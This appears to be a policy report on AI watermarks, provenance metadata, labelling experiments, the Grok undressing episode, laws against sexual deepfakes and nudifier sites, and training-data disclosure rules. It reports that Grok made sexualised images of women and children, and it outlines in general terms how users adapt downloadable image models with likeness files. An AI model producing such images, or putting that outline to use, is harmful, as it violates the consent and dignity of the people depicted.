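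A simplified version shows why the method works better on some texts than on others. Suppose each step has only two candidates, each equally likely to get a 0 or a 1. If the candidates are different tokens, the winner has a 1 three times out of four. A hundred watermarked tokens would then contain about 75 ones, compared with about 50 in ordinary text, and luck alone rarely moves that count by more than ten.

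But when the model is nearly certain what comes next, both draws usually produce the same token, so the tournament can't affect the choice. If the candidates differ at only one step in ten, the expected count falls from 75 to 52.5, which looks like chance. Detection then requires a much longer passage. To catch half of all watermarked passages while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones, a detector would need about 22 tokens if the candidates always differed and about 2,200 if they differed one time in ten. Computer code and short factual answers are closer to the second case because they leave the model few acceptable choices.

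Image watermarks work similarly. The software makes small changes to the picture that people do not notice but a detector can find.

Provenance metadata is stored in a file beside the pixels or sound, without changing them. It can record which tool made the content and how people edited it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. C2PA software signs the metadata cryptographically, so anyone can check who signed it and whether somebody has tampered with it since. A valid signature is much more informative than a watermark detector's score.

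The note is also much easier to lose than a watermark. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) reports that social media platforms often strip metadata automatically from uploaded pictures to save bandwidth and protect privacy. A watermark is part of the content, so it survives ordinary copying. This is why the code of practice calls for both. But people can lose or remove either kind of mark, and some tools never add one, so a missing mark does not show that a human made something.

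### Few fakes arrive with a label

Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators before Article 50 applied. Only 38% had adequate machine-readable marking, and 8% put a visible label on deepfakes. The researchers did not intend this as a test of compliance, but it shows how little companies did voluntarily. Customers often want pictures without any sign of AI, which discourages marking. But a large developer benefits from being able to recognise its own output, because models get worse when they train on too much AI-generated material.

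The duty also applies to a finished system, such as an app or website, not to the model inside it. A developer that publishes only a model's weights has no marking duty under Article 50, but anyone who builds an app on that model does, even if the app is free and open-source. Regulators therefore have to enforce the duty against a large number of small app makers, many of them outside Europe.

The largest companies have begun marking text, but it's hard to say how well this works. Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages, and it caught 39% of watermarked prose passages 200 tokens long and 56 to 59% of those 400 tokens long.

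The detector was barely better than chance at telling watermarked code from unmarked code, scoring 0.55 on one model and 0.57 on the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Between 25 and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. Most of the samples were also short, which made detection even harder.

The main problem with watermarked code is that nobody can find the watermark. The experiment gives little support to the complaint, made by many Claude users in August, that a watermark would ruin their code. The share of programs that passed their tests fell by about three percentage points on one model and did not measurably change on the other.

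Claude and Gemini may do better than these small models did, especially with a more sophisticated detector. Outsiders cannot check this because neither company has released matching sets of answers with and without the watermark, or disclosed whether it switches the watermark off where the next token is too predictable. Anthropic promised a public detector, but the company will set the error rates and decide who can use it. Nemecek and colleagues regard this lack of verification, rather than watermarking itself, as the real failure of governance. They propose that companies release matching answers and their watermark settings, and that accredited auditors inspect how the companies manage their keys.

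Platforms lose many of the marks that generators add. In October 2025, Indicator reported that it had published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169, or about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool.

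In March 2026, Indicator published a second audit, which used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Whether a post got a label depended on the tool that made the content, the device used to upload it and the platform. Meta's image generator did not seem to add C2PA metadata, although Meta sits on the coalition's steering committee.

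Both audits predate the European duty. They were a fairly easy test, because they used well-known generators whose makers had promised to mark their output. Platforms would probably score lower on a random sample of the fakes in circulation, because some come from tools that add no marks. Article 50 does not fully fix the problem at this link, because its duties fall on the providers and deployers of AI systems, and a platform that merely hosts someone else's post is neither. The EU's Digital Services Act may give large platforms a separate reason to act, because they can face liability for spreading content that poses risks to society.

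These are mostly failures of implementation. Companies know how to write and read metadata, and fines or better audits could make them do it more consistently. Whether labels protect the people who see them from deception is a separate question about the theory behind the policy.

### Whether a label changes what people believe

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant rated a policy that few people have strong views about, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, then read a message in favour of it written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then rated the policy again. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, another that a human policy expert had, and the third nothing about the author.

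Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. In the group shown the AI label, 94.6% of people believed it, but the group's views shifted about as much as those of people who saw no label (a difference of 0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The interval allows for a small effect, but even at its most favourable end, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the persuasion. Labels also didn't change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

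Calling the model an "expert" may have made the label more flattering than a real one would be. The messages were also evidence-based, and the researchers had corrected their factual errors, so readers had little reason to discount them. Learning who wrote an argument for paying student athletes doesn't change how good the argument is. A label records how something was made, which matters much more for a video offered as proof that an event took place.

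Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), psychologists at the University of Bristol, tested that situation in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They showed people a deepfake in which a fictional local official admits to taking a bribe. Some participants first saw a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others saw a specific warning that this video was one. They also made a real video with an actor and the same script. The table gives the share of participants in their second experiment (275 people) who thought the man was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

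| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession, and 10.4% of them thought he was guilty because of what they saw. Against that baseline, the specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's influence.

A reduction of half is substantial for a one-sentence warning. It is odd that the other half remained, because a fabricated confession is no evidence of guilt. Some participants did not believe the warning, but in the first experiment, 53.8% of those who agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that the man was guilty. A third experiment, about a vegan influencer who supposedly ate a burger, gave similar results, with the share falling from 87.5% to 56%.

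Each figure from the second experiment comes from a small group of 34 to 48 people. The official was fictional, so some people may have treated the confession as part of a story rather than as evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they cannot rule this out.

A larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern. It showed people in Britain a deepfake of a witness naming a local politician as the driver in a hit-and-run accident. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, a warning that the video was likely a deepfake and its content therefore probably false clearly reduced belief in the politician's guilt. But viewers who got the warning still thought the politician guiltier than people who never saw the video.

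Labels also helped in an experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues that was closer to ordinary scrolling. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half with real news photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images that had circulated online, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. Participants judged whether each event had happened. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations. A "Misleading" label did no better.

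An earlier American experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, which the German study followed closely, found a drop of 0.14 standard deviations for "AI-generated" and 0.27 for "Manipulated". Stronger wording may help in some settings. The main difference from the null result on policy messages, though, is probably what the researchers asked. Labels make people less sure that a pictured event took place, but do not make them find an argument weaker.

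Labels that reduce belief do not always change behaviour. Clark and Lewandowsky cite a study in which AI labels reduced belief in online content but had little effect on whether people said they would engage with it.

### When labels backfire

If some fakes carry a label, viewers may assume that everything else is real. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this by labelling only three of the six AI images. Seeing labels raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth of the direct effect. The increase was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled fakes, though the increase for fakes was not statistically significant. Part of this side effect may be welcome, since people became slightly more willing to believe real photographs.

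How much this matters depends on how many fakes a platform catches. Given the average increase of 0.019 for unlabelled images and the decrease of 0.091 for labelled ones, average belief in AI images falls if a platform labels more than about 17% of them and rises if it labels fewer. With the smaller estimate for unlabelled fakes, the break-even point is about 11%. Instagram's rate in the March audit was 14%, between the two, so its labels may not have improved its users' overall ability to spot fakes. This calculation is rough, partly because people who see very few labels may not draw any conclusion from their absence, and the experiment did not vary how many labels people saw.

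More worryingly, Lin and Zhang found in *Visible sources and invisible risks* that labelling posts as AI-generated made true ones less credible and false ones more credible. In 2024 they asked 433 people in China to rate the credibility of eight social media posts about food and health, all written by GPT-4. Half were true and half were based on rumours that experts had debunked. A red notice that the text was AI-generated lowered the ratings of the true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

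Lin and Zhang suggest that readers associate machines with objectivity, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, and with coldness, which hurts a careful explanation. A simpler explanation is that the label may just have made readers less confident in their own judgement. The researchers had chosen true posts that people already found credible and false posts that people already doubted, so lower confidence would push both ratings towards the middle of the scale and produce much the same result. Eight posts on two topics are too few to show which explanation is right. Under either one, a label about origin is a poor substitute for a label about accuracy. Most AI-generated health advice is not a hoax, and a law that makes people trust the correct advice less does some harm.

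### Marks for platforms and investigators

Defenders of marking can reply that platforms can use marks too. A platform that detects a mark can show the post to fewer people or look more closely at the account behind it, even if no reader responds to a label. Gallegos and colleagues say their experiment did not explore whether labelling policies might curb the spread of AI-generated material. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the coalition's metadata but sometimes use it internally without displaying it.

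Journalists and fact-checkers benefit too. A reader may half-believe a flagged video, but a reporter who gets a positive result from OpenAI's detector can write that the picture came from OpenAI. Fact-checkers currently have to upload a file to each company's tool in turn, as IPTC notes. The code's February 2027 deadline for a shared method is meant to fix this, and it may matter more than any of the code's rules on visible labels.

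The detection tools are not ready yet. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors at thirteen companies large enough to fall under California's law. They could find no dedicated public detector at seven of them, apparently in breach of the new rules. Only one of the other companies' detectors identified every image that its own company's generator had made.

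Even a perfect detector finds only content from tools that add marks. That probably includes much careless deception, such as a fake flood photograph that someone makes with a popular chatbot and posts for attention. It includes much less of what professional influence campaigns produce, because their organisers can choose tools that don't add marks. Nobody knows how large either share is. Platforms also use the marks privately, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether this reduces the spread of harmful content.

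### Four kinds of deception

"Deception" covers several harms, and watermarks and labels can do more against some than others. Sexual deepfakes are a separate problem because they harm the person shown even when every viewer knows they are fake.

**Political persuasion.** Visible labels are most likely to help against fabricated footage of a candidate. The experiments suggest that a specific warning, shown before the video, removes perhaps half of the video's influence. The average effect in practice would be smaller, since platforms miss many fakes and ordinary labels are less prominent than a warning on its own page. There is no good evidence that labels make written arguments any less persuasive. A campaign that floods a comment section with AI-written posts also deceives people about how many supporters it has. A watermark could help the platform find these posts, but comments are short,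 and the tests of SynthID-Text suggest that most short passages would go undetected.

In impersonation fraud, a fraudster might use a cloned voice to call a parent, pose as their daughter and ask for money. Of the steps a watermark depends on, changing the victim's mind may be the most likely to work, because a parent who learned during the call that the voice was synthetic would have little reason left to pay. But a phone call does not pass through a social media feed, so the phone, the messaging app or the bank would have to check for the watermark while the victim was still deciding. The fraudster would also have to use a tool that adds a watermark, and has good reason to avoid one. None of the label experiments involved a request for money, so this assessment rests on reasoning about those steps rather than on measurement. Watermarks could still help the police establish afterwards which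 company's tool produced a recording.

**Doubt about real footage.** A politician caught on camera can claim that the video is a deepfake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend, and the Bristol experiment suggests that it is real. When the genuine video was falsely flagged as a deepfake, the share of participants who found the official guilty because of it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. Marks on AI content cannot refute such a claim, because the politician can always say that the forger used an unmarked tool. Marking real footage is more direct. If a camera or news agency signs its recordings with provenance metadata, an honest witness has evidence of where the footage came from. Article 50 does not require such signatures. The marks it requires on AI content might help indirectly, since belief in real photographs rose slightly among the German participants, but they could also do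 harm if platforms put AI labels on genuine pictures by mistake. China at least penalises the mislabelling of human work.

General warnings are a bad idea for the same reason. In the Bristol experiment, reminding people that deepfakes exist did not make them more likely to identify the fake video as fake, but it did make them less willing to rely on the real one. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding such warnings altogether.

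**Academic cheating.** An essay is longer than a comment, so a text watermark is easier to detect in it, and a teacher has time to check. Suppose 200 of 1,000 students hand in unedited 400-token answers from a watermarked model. A teacher using a detector as good as the one Nemecek and colleagues tested would catch about 116 of them and wrongly flag about 8 of the 800 honest students. That might be accurate enough to justify asking a flagged student some questions.

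But a detector recognises only its own company's key. A teacher who checks every essay against ten companies' detectors, each with a 1% error rate, would wrongly flag nearly 10% of honest students, or about 77 of the 800, if the errors are independent. Companies could set stricter thresholds, but their detectors would then catch fewer cheats. Watermarks are close to useless for programming assignments.

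OpenAI gave the risk of false accusations as one reason for not releasing a text watermark in 2024. It also worried about students and others who write in a second language and rely more on AI. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark shows only that the model was involved, not that it wrote the text. A student who writes an essay alone and then asks Claude to correct the grammar may hand in work that carries the watermark. Nobody outside the company has measured how often that happens, and a student who disputes the result would have to use the company's own detector.

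## Marking, takedown duties and bans against sexual deepfakes

People also use image generators to make fake nudes of real people, mostly women and girls. Labels would do little to help the victims, even if every generator marked these pictures perfectly, every platform displayed the label and every viewer believed it. A woman's colleagues could know that a nude of her was fake and still look at it and pass it round.

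### Harm to the viewer and harm to the person shown

*Position* (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes harm to a deepfake's viewers from harm to its subject, the person it shows. A deepfake harms viewers when it makes them believe something false, for example when a fraudster imitates a friend. It harms the subject when it uses their likeness in a way they did not agree to. A political deepfake may do both. With sexual images the main question is consent, and knowing how someone made the image doesn't answer it, because a real photograph leaked by a former partner harms the person shown, while an artist's AI-made nude self-portrait harms nobody.

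Prominent forums for sexual deepfakes already call their content fake, and people visit them anyway. Labels can also make matters worse. If a platform's policy is to label AI images, an abuser who is open about using AI may escape removal. If a detector classifies a leaked photograph as authentic, the victim loses the chance to deny it. Qiwei and colleagues would still use detection, but as a private signal that prompts a platform to hide the picture.

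Victims' accounts support the distinction. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) describes the case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who was targeted in 2018 with a fabricated pornographic video. Few people believed the video was real, but it set off a torrent of sexual abuse and rape threats. Mahr also cites research in which survivors of real and fake intimate images report anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress.

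Ornelas (2026) spoke to a journalist in Rio de Janeiro for *How the AI Deepfake Boom is Outpacing Europe's Safeguards*. Whenever the journalist enters a lift full of men, she now wonders whether they have seen the fake nudes of her. The police acted as if she was overreacting because the photos were fake, and a British sex worker got a similar response. Labels are supposed to tell people that an image is fake, but in both cases the police already knew this and took it as a reason to do less.

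Deception still causes some of the harm. Ornelas describes a refugee in Turkey who had done sex work and whose colleague sent them fake nudes and threatened to report them to the authorities. If the colleague meant to use the pictures as evidence, the threat would be weaker if the authorities could tell they were fake. A label might also save someone's job. But it can't undo the sexual humiliation, which doesn't depend on anyone being fooled.

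### The Grok episode

Users of the social network X found they could get Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress women in photographs. They often made the request in a public reply to a woman's own post, and Grok would publish the result there. Fedorczyk reports in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?* that Grok depicted people, including children as young as eleven, in underwear, bikinis, transparent clothes and sexualised poses.

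Grok had been making sexualised images of ordinary women for months, despite earlier warnings. Requests surged in late December 2025 after Elon Musk, who controls X and Grok's developer xAI, shared a Grok image of an undressed woman on a rocket. Qiwei and colleagues cite estimates that users asked for 4.4 million images in the following week, about fourteen times as many as in the week before. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made more than 3 million sexualised images, including at least 23,000 of children.

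X at first put the responsibility on users. On 3 January Musk said that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January X limited image generation to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it added safeguards against edits that undress people. Officials in France and India announced investigations. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened one on 12 January, and the European Commission did the same on 26 January. The British government also brought into force an offence of creating sexual deepfakes, which Parliament had passed in 2025.

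The safeguards seem to have worked better than removing images did. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted more than 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. Most dated from the end of December to 11 January. People still posted over 33,000 such requests in February and over 15,000 in March, but Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling them. In late March, sexualised images that Grok had made in December were still on X.

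Grok was an unusually easy case, though, because one identifiable company with a business to protect controlled both the generator and the platform. Nobody measured how many disappointed users switched to another tool.

### Three points at which a law can act

| Lever | When it acts | Who has to act first | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown duty | After publication | Usually the victim, by reporting the image | US Take It Down Act, platform duties since May 2026 |
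| Criminal penalty | After someone makes or shares an image, though fear of it may deter others | Police and prosecutors | UK offence of creating such images, since February 2026 |
| Ban on tools | Before the image exists | Regulators, if the tool's maker doesn't comply | EU AI Act, since 2 December 2026 |

The American law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, without consent. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, also sets a 48-hour deadline. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeted and Ignored* that EU law sets no fixed deadline.

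### Takedown duties

A takedown deadline helps someone who has found an image on a large, cooperative platform, but many victims never find the image or find it too late. Removal from a platform also doesn't remove copies sent privately. Ornelas describes a Polish sex worker whose former girlfriend sent fake nudes directly to the victim's family. The pictures also spread online and eventually revealed the victim's address. Forty-eight hours is also a long time in a surge, since at the January rate Grok was making about a million images of all kinds every two days.

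Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" it. Of these, only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 had a page that showed their biography or portrait beside a link to an AI tool, inviting visitors to make the images themselves. A takedown rule for intimate images would not apply to such a page, because it contains none. Shultz and colleagues add that the strongest EU duties fall on the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small and often offshore sites.

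The American definitions leave further gaps. The Act covers nudity and sexual conduct, so it misses ordinary bikini pictures, which were among the images Grok produced. It also covers an AI-made image only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one. That test is better suited to preventing deception than humiliation, and an abuser might argue that the Act doesn't cover a picture with a conspicuous "AI-generated" label.

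The platform duty is less than seven months old, so there has been little time to learn whether it helps victims. The number of removals isn't enough to tell, because it also rises when there is more abuse. Shultz and colleagues recommend measuring prevention instead.

### Criminal penalties

A criminal offence can cover images that never appear on a public platform. It also suits the many cases where the abuser is an ex-partner, a colleague or a classmate, because the victim can often name a suspect. A teenager who knows that making a sexual deepfake of a classmate is a crime may decide not to do it.

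When the abusers are strangers, police first have to find them. More than 20 accounts attacked the journalist in Rio. X took down the pictures when she reported them, but many of the accounts were bots or had no identifiable owner, and she could not trace the people behind them. Since the chance of being caught deters people more than the size of the penalty does, longer sentences would not help much in such cases.

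The evidence on displacement is discouraging but vague. Qiwei and colleagues write that after Britain criminalised sharing, the abuse moved to non-compliant platforms and encrypted apps such as Telegram, and that the tools remain accessible in South Korea, which criminalised even possession. Neither observation shows that the total amount of abuse stayed the same, because some people may have stopped and nobody has counted them.

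Some abusers also seem to think the law doesn't apply to them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found a user on the message board 4chan arguing that undressing someone in a photograph cannot be illegal because the naked version does not exist. A publicity campaign could correct that belief cheaply.

### The EU's ban on the tools

The backlash over Grok led the EU to add a ban to its AI Act. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prohibits companies from supplying an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of them in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It separately bans systems that make child sexual abuse material.

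The ban applies when a system is intended to make such material. It also applies when a system has another purpose, but users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical modification, and the supplier lacks adequate safeguards. This second rule could cover a general chatbot like Grok. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

A company or professional who uses a system to make this material also breaks the AI Act. The Act exempts personal use here, as it does for labelling, so dealing with private users is mostly left to national criminal law.

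In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that removing content after the harm, or being transparent about it, is "not nearly enough". This is a sound reason to act earlier. Nearly all AI-made nudes come from a generating tool, so the ban's pathway share is high, but it is uncertain how many of these tools the ban will reach and where their users will go.

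### The market for nudifiers

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 websites that let a user upload a photograph of a real person and get back a sexual image or video. Together they had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, and the largest had over 9 million. Most offer a few free pictures and then charge, sometimes as little as $1 an image.

British experience suggests that these sites won't comply voluntarily. Since July 2025, Britain has required sites with pornographic content to check visitors' ages. In April 2026, the institute could reach 163 nudifier sites from Britain. Two of them checked ages, 61 asked visitors to click a button saying they were adults, and 100 did not ask about age.

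The early signs in the EU are similar. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that on the morning of 2 December nine of the ten most visited nudifiers were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. A separate test gave ten sites a realistic picture of a person who does not exist. None refused it because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. The test avoided abusing a real person, but it can't prove that a site would ignore a real person's lack of consent. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process photographs, or letting testers legally use real pictures that volunteers donate.

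One day is too soon to judge a ban, although the companies had known about it since July. The only site of the ten that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). If the ban was the reason, it may work best on operators with legal ties to the EU, which many don't have. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 14 companies behind the sites it studied, registered in places including Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. None was registered solely in a country with transparent ownership rules.

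Enforcement is also split between the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office handles systems whose model and product come from the same company, such as xAI's Grok, and systems built into very large platforms. National authorities handle the rest, including the many small sites that run someone else's model. Ireland's authority is five months old. Austria had not named one when the ban began, which the Austrian Greens complained about (Grüne, 2026).

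Regulators may achieve more by targeting the companies the sites depend on. About 58% of the 181 sites use Cloudflare to deliver and protect their pages, and many sites that look independent share an operator. The ten largest sites got a quarter of their visits from unpaid search results and about 3.6% from social media, led by YouTube and X. Just over half of their visits came directly from people who already knew the address or had saved it, so removing search results would not stop those visits.

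The most encouraging evidence comes from app stores. The institute easily found nudifier apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but found none with the same searches in June. The real drop is probably smaller, because an app sold as a photo editor can still nudify photos. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. It made the request under the Digital Services Act because the ban covers the suppliers and users of AI systems, not the stores that list them.

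Pressure on payment companies has limits because some sites show a familiar card checkout but convert the payment into cryptocurrency, and some accept an in-app currency that users buy through Apple or Google. A site that loses its web host can also move quickly to another. Removals would therefore achieve little unless the main hosts, domain sellers and payment companies acted together and kept doing so.

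### Lawful images and wrongful removals

A 48-hour deadline gives a platform a reason to remove a picture before checking whether the report is valid. The American law protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith, and does not require it to offer an appeal. Someone could use a false report to remove journalism, satire or a performer's own work. Sex workers could lose income from wrongful removals. They also struggle to use the system when they are victims, because platforms often ask for identifying details that could expose them.

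Qiwei and colleagues answer that leaving an abusive image online is worse than wrongly removing a consensual one, because a platform can restore the consensual image but can't reverse the harm from the abusive one. This is a good argument for hiding a reported image at once, but a weaker one for removing it permanently without hearing from the person who posted it. A law could require platforms to hide reported images quickly and hear appeals promptly, and could penalize people who repeatedly file false reports.

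The EU ban poses less risk to finished works because it targets tools. It doesn't cover cartoons, other unrealistic images, or edits that don't expose more of the body. But a filter can't detect whether the person in a photograph has consented, so a cautious company may block all nudity, including pictures that adults want to make of themselves.

The definition may also be too narrow. On a plain reading, "intimate parts" does not clearly include a woman's body in a bikini, so some of the images that caused the scandal might be legal to generate. Images edited to remove a Muslim woman's headscarf, which Qiwei and colleagues count as abuse, might also be legal. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so it can still clarify these cases. A broader definition would protect more people but make ordinary fashion and swimwear tools harder to offer.

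### Downloadable models

A determined user can make sexual deepfakes without a website. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue describes people who follow a guide on 4chan, download a free image model, run it on their own computer and share the results anonymously. To depict a particular person, they can adapt the model with a small file made from a handful of photographs. Since late 2022, researchers have found nearly 35,000 such files for real people available to download. When CivitAI, a site for sharing image models, banned them, the files moved to Hugging Face.

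The EU can act against a site that runs an open-weight model for its customers. Mantzarlis found at least two nudifiers sending photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, which is made by the Chinese company Alibaba. It is much less clear whether the ban covers releasing a general model that becomes a nudifier only after a user adds another file. That depends partly on whether the addition counts as a "significant technical modification". Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models, but even with a clear rule, regulators could not recall the copies people already have.

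Technical defences can help a little. Software can make tiny changes to a photograph that disrupt AI editing, even by a model running on someone's own computer. But these changes often stop working after compression or a model update, and they don't protect pictures already online.

Qiwei and colleagues defend imperfect barriers because many abusers are teenagers or ex-partners with little technical skill. The size of the commercial market supports their argument. Free models have been available for years, yet tens of millions of people a month still visit websites that make the deepfakes for them, and many might not bother if they had to spend an afternoon installing software. The most important unknown about the ban is how many would give up. A fall in visits to the banned sites would not measure this, because some former visitors would have switched to Telegram or a model at home.

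## Disclosure rules for training data

Chatbots and image generators get most of their abilities from their training data, so a lawmaker who wants to act before a harmful output exists can start there. California and the EU now require developers to publish a description of that data. Supporters say this will help with copyright, bias and illegal material, and in principle the descriptions might also show whether a model has learned dangerous technical knowledge. But for a description to get an author paid or a picture deleted, someone has to read it, learn something new from it and have the power to act. The right person to do this depends on the harm.

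### What the two laws require

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since 2022 must post a high-level summary of the datasets used to train it. The summary must say where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and when and how the developer collected and cleaned it, respectively. It must also say whether the data includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic (machine-generated) material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. Under the law's text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, training includes testing and fine-tuning.

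The EU AI Act requires a public summary of the training data for every general-purpose AI model, whatever its size. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the summary should help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights. Developers must fill in a template that the Commission published in July 2025. It covers public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, as well as how the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

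| | California's AB 2013 | EU public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Developer's choice | Commission template |
| Scraped websites | Sources or owners of the datasets | Top 10% of domains by amount of data (5% for small firms) |
| Duty begins | January 2026 | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones |
| Enforcement | No agency named; up to $2,500 per violation under a general law on unfair competition | Commission, since August 2026; fines of up to 3% of yearly turnover |

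Neither law requires a list of individual works. The EU's rule on domains is more demanding than it looks. A developer that scraped ten million domains would have to name a million of them, including most newspapers but probably not an illustrator's personal site.

xAI sued California in December 2025. It argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets and forces it to speak, in breach of the US Constitution. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he faulted the company for resorting to "generalizations and hypotheticals". On free speech, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his reasoning that the law gives the public information it needs to choose between AI models, which makes it closer to a rule about product information than to a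 rule about opinions.

The decision is not final. Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI asked a federal appeals court on 18 November to reverse the ruling, and that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. xAI has to comply with the disclosure law until the court rules.

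### What companies have published

xAI's lawyers warned that the California law "hands competitors a roadmap", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The first disclosures would not get a competitor very far. OpenAI and Anthropic offered broad descriptions that kept close to the law's phrase "high-level summary" and left out details of particular datasets, as PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports.

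In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) scored the European summaries on up to 242 points, such as whether a field was complete and whether a reader could act on the answer. By January 2026 they had found only five documents to grade, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The best came from Apertus, a Swiss public project. In the worst, for Microsoft's Phi-4, the answer to a question about public data was that Microsoft follows all relevant laws on personal information. Microsoft had not labelled that document as its official summary, so it may not have been meant as one.

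Many more companies published summaries once fines became possible. Two of the same researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which keeps a public tracker. The lab counted 39 summaries on 7 August, five days after enforcement began, and 80 by 2 December. Quality has not improved as much. In the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the French developer Pleias gets the top grade for both transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. The lab also lists 46 models without a summary that it thinks need one.

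A low grade does not prove that a developer broke the law, because the method gives credit for optional details and a developer with simple data has less to explain. Some of the 46 models without their own summary may also be covered by the summary for a closely related model. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and outsiders can't tell whether the two differ enough to need separate summaries.

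But some gaps are obvious. The template has a field for the domains a developer scraped, yet no provider had named the specific websites it crawls, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but not which edition. The archive changes with every edition, so a reader cannot look up which pages the model learned from.

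### Unpaid use of copyrighted work

Authors and artists have the most obvious use for disclosure. An author who suspects that a developer copied their book wants to know whether it is in the training data and how the developer got it. The author could then ask for a licence fee or sue.

The summaries do not answer either question. Popular AI points out that an illustrator may learn the name of a dataset and the dates of collection, but not whether it contains a particular drawing. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that creators need "membership access", a way to submit a work and find out whether it is in the training data. No current disclosure law requires this. Studying a model's output is a poor substitute, because a model can memorise a text without repeating it, and can sometimes complete, word for word, a passage that was never in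 its training data.

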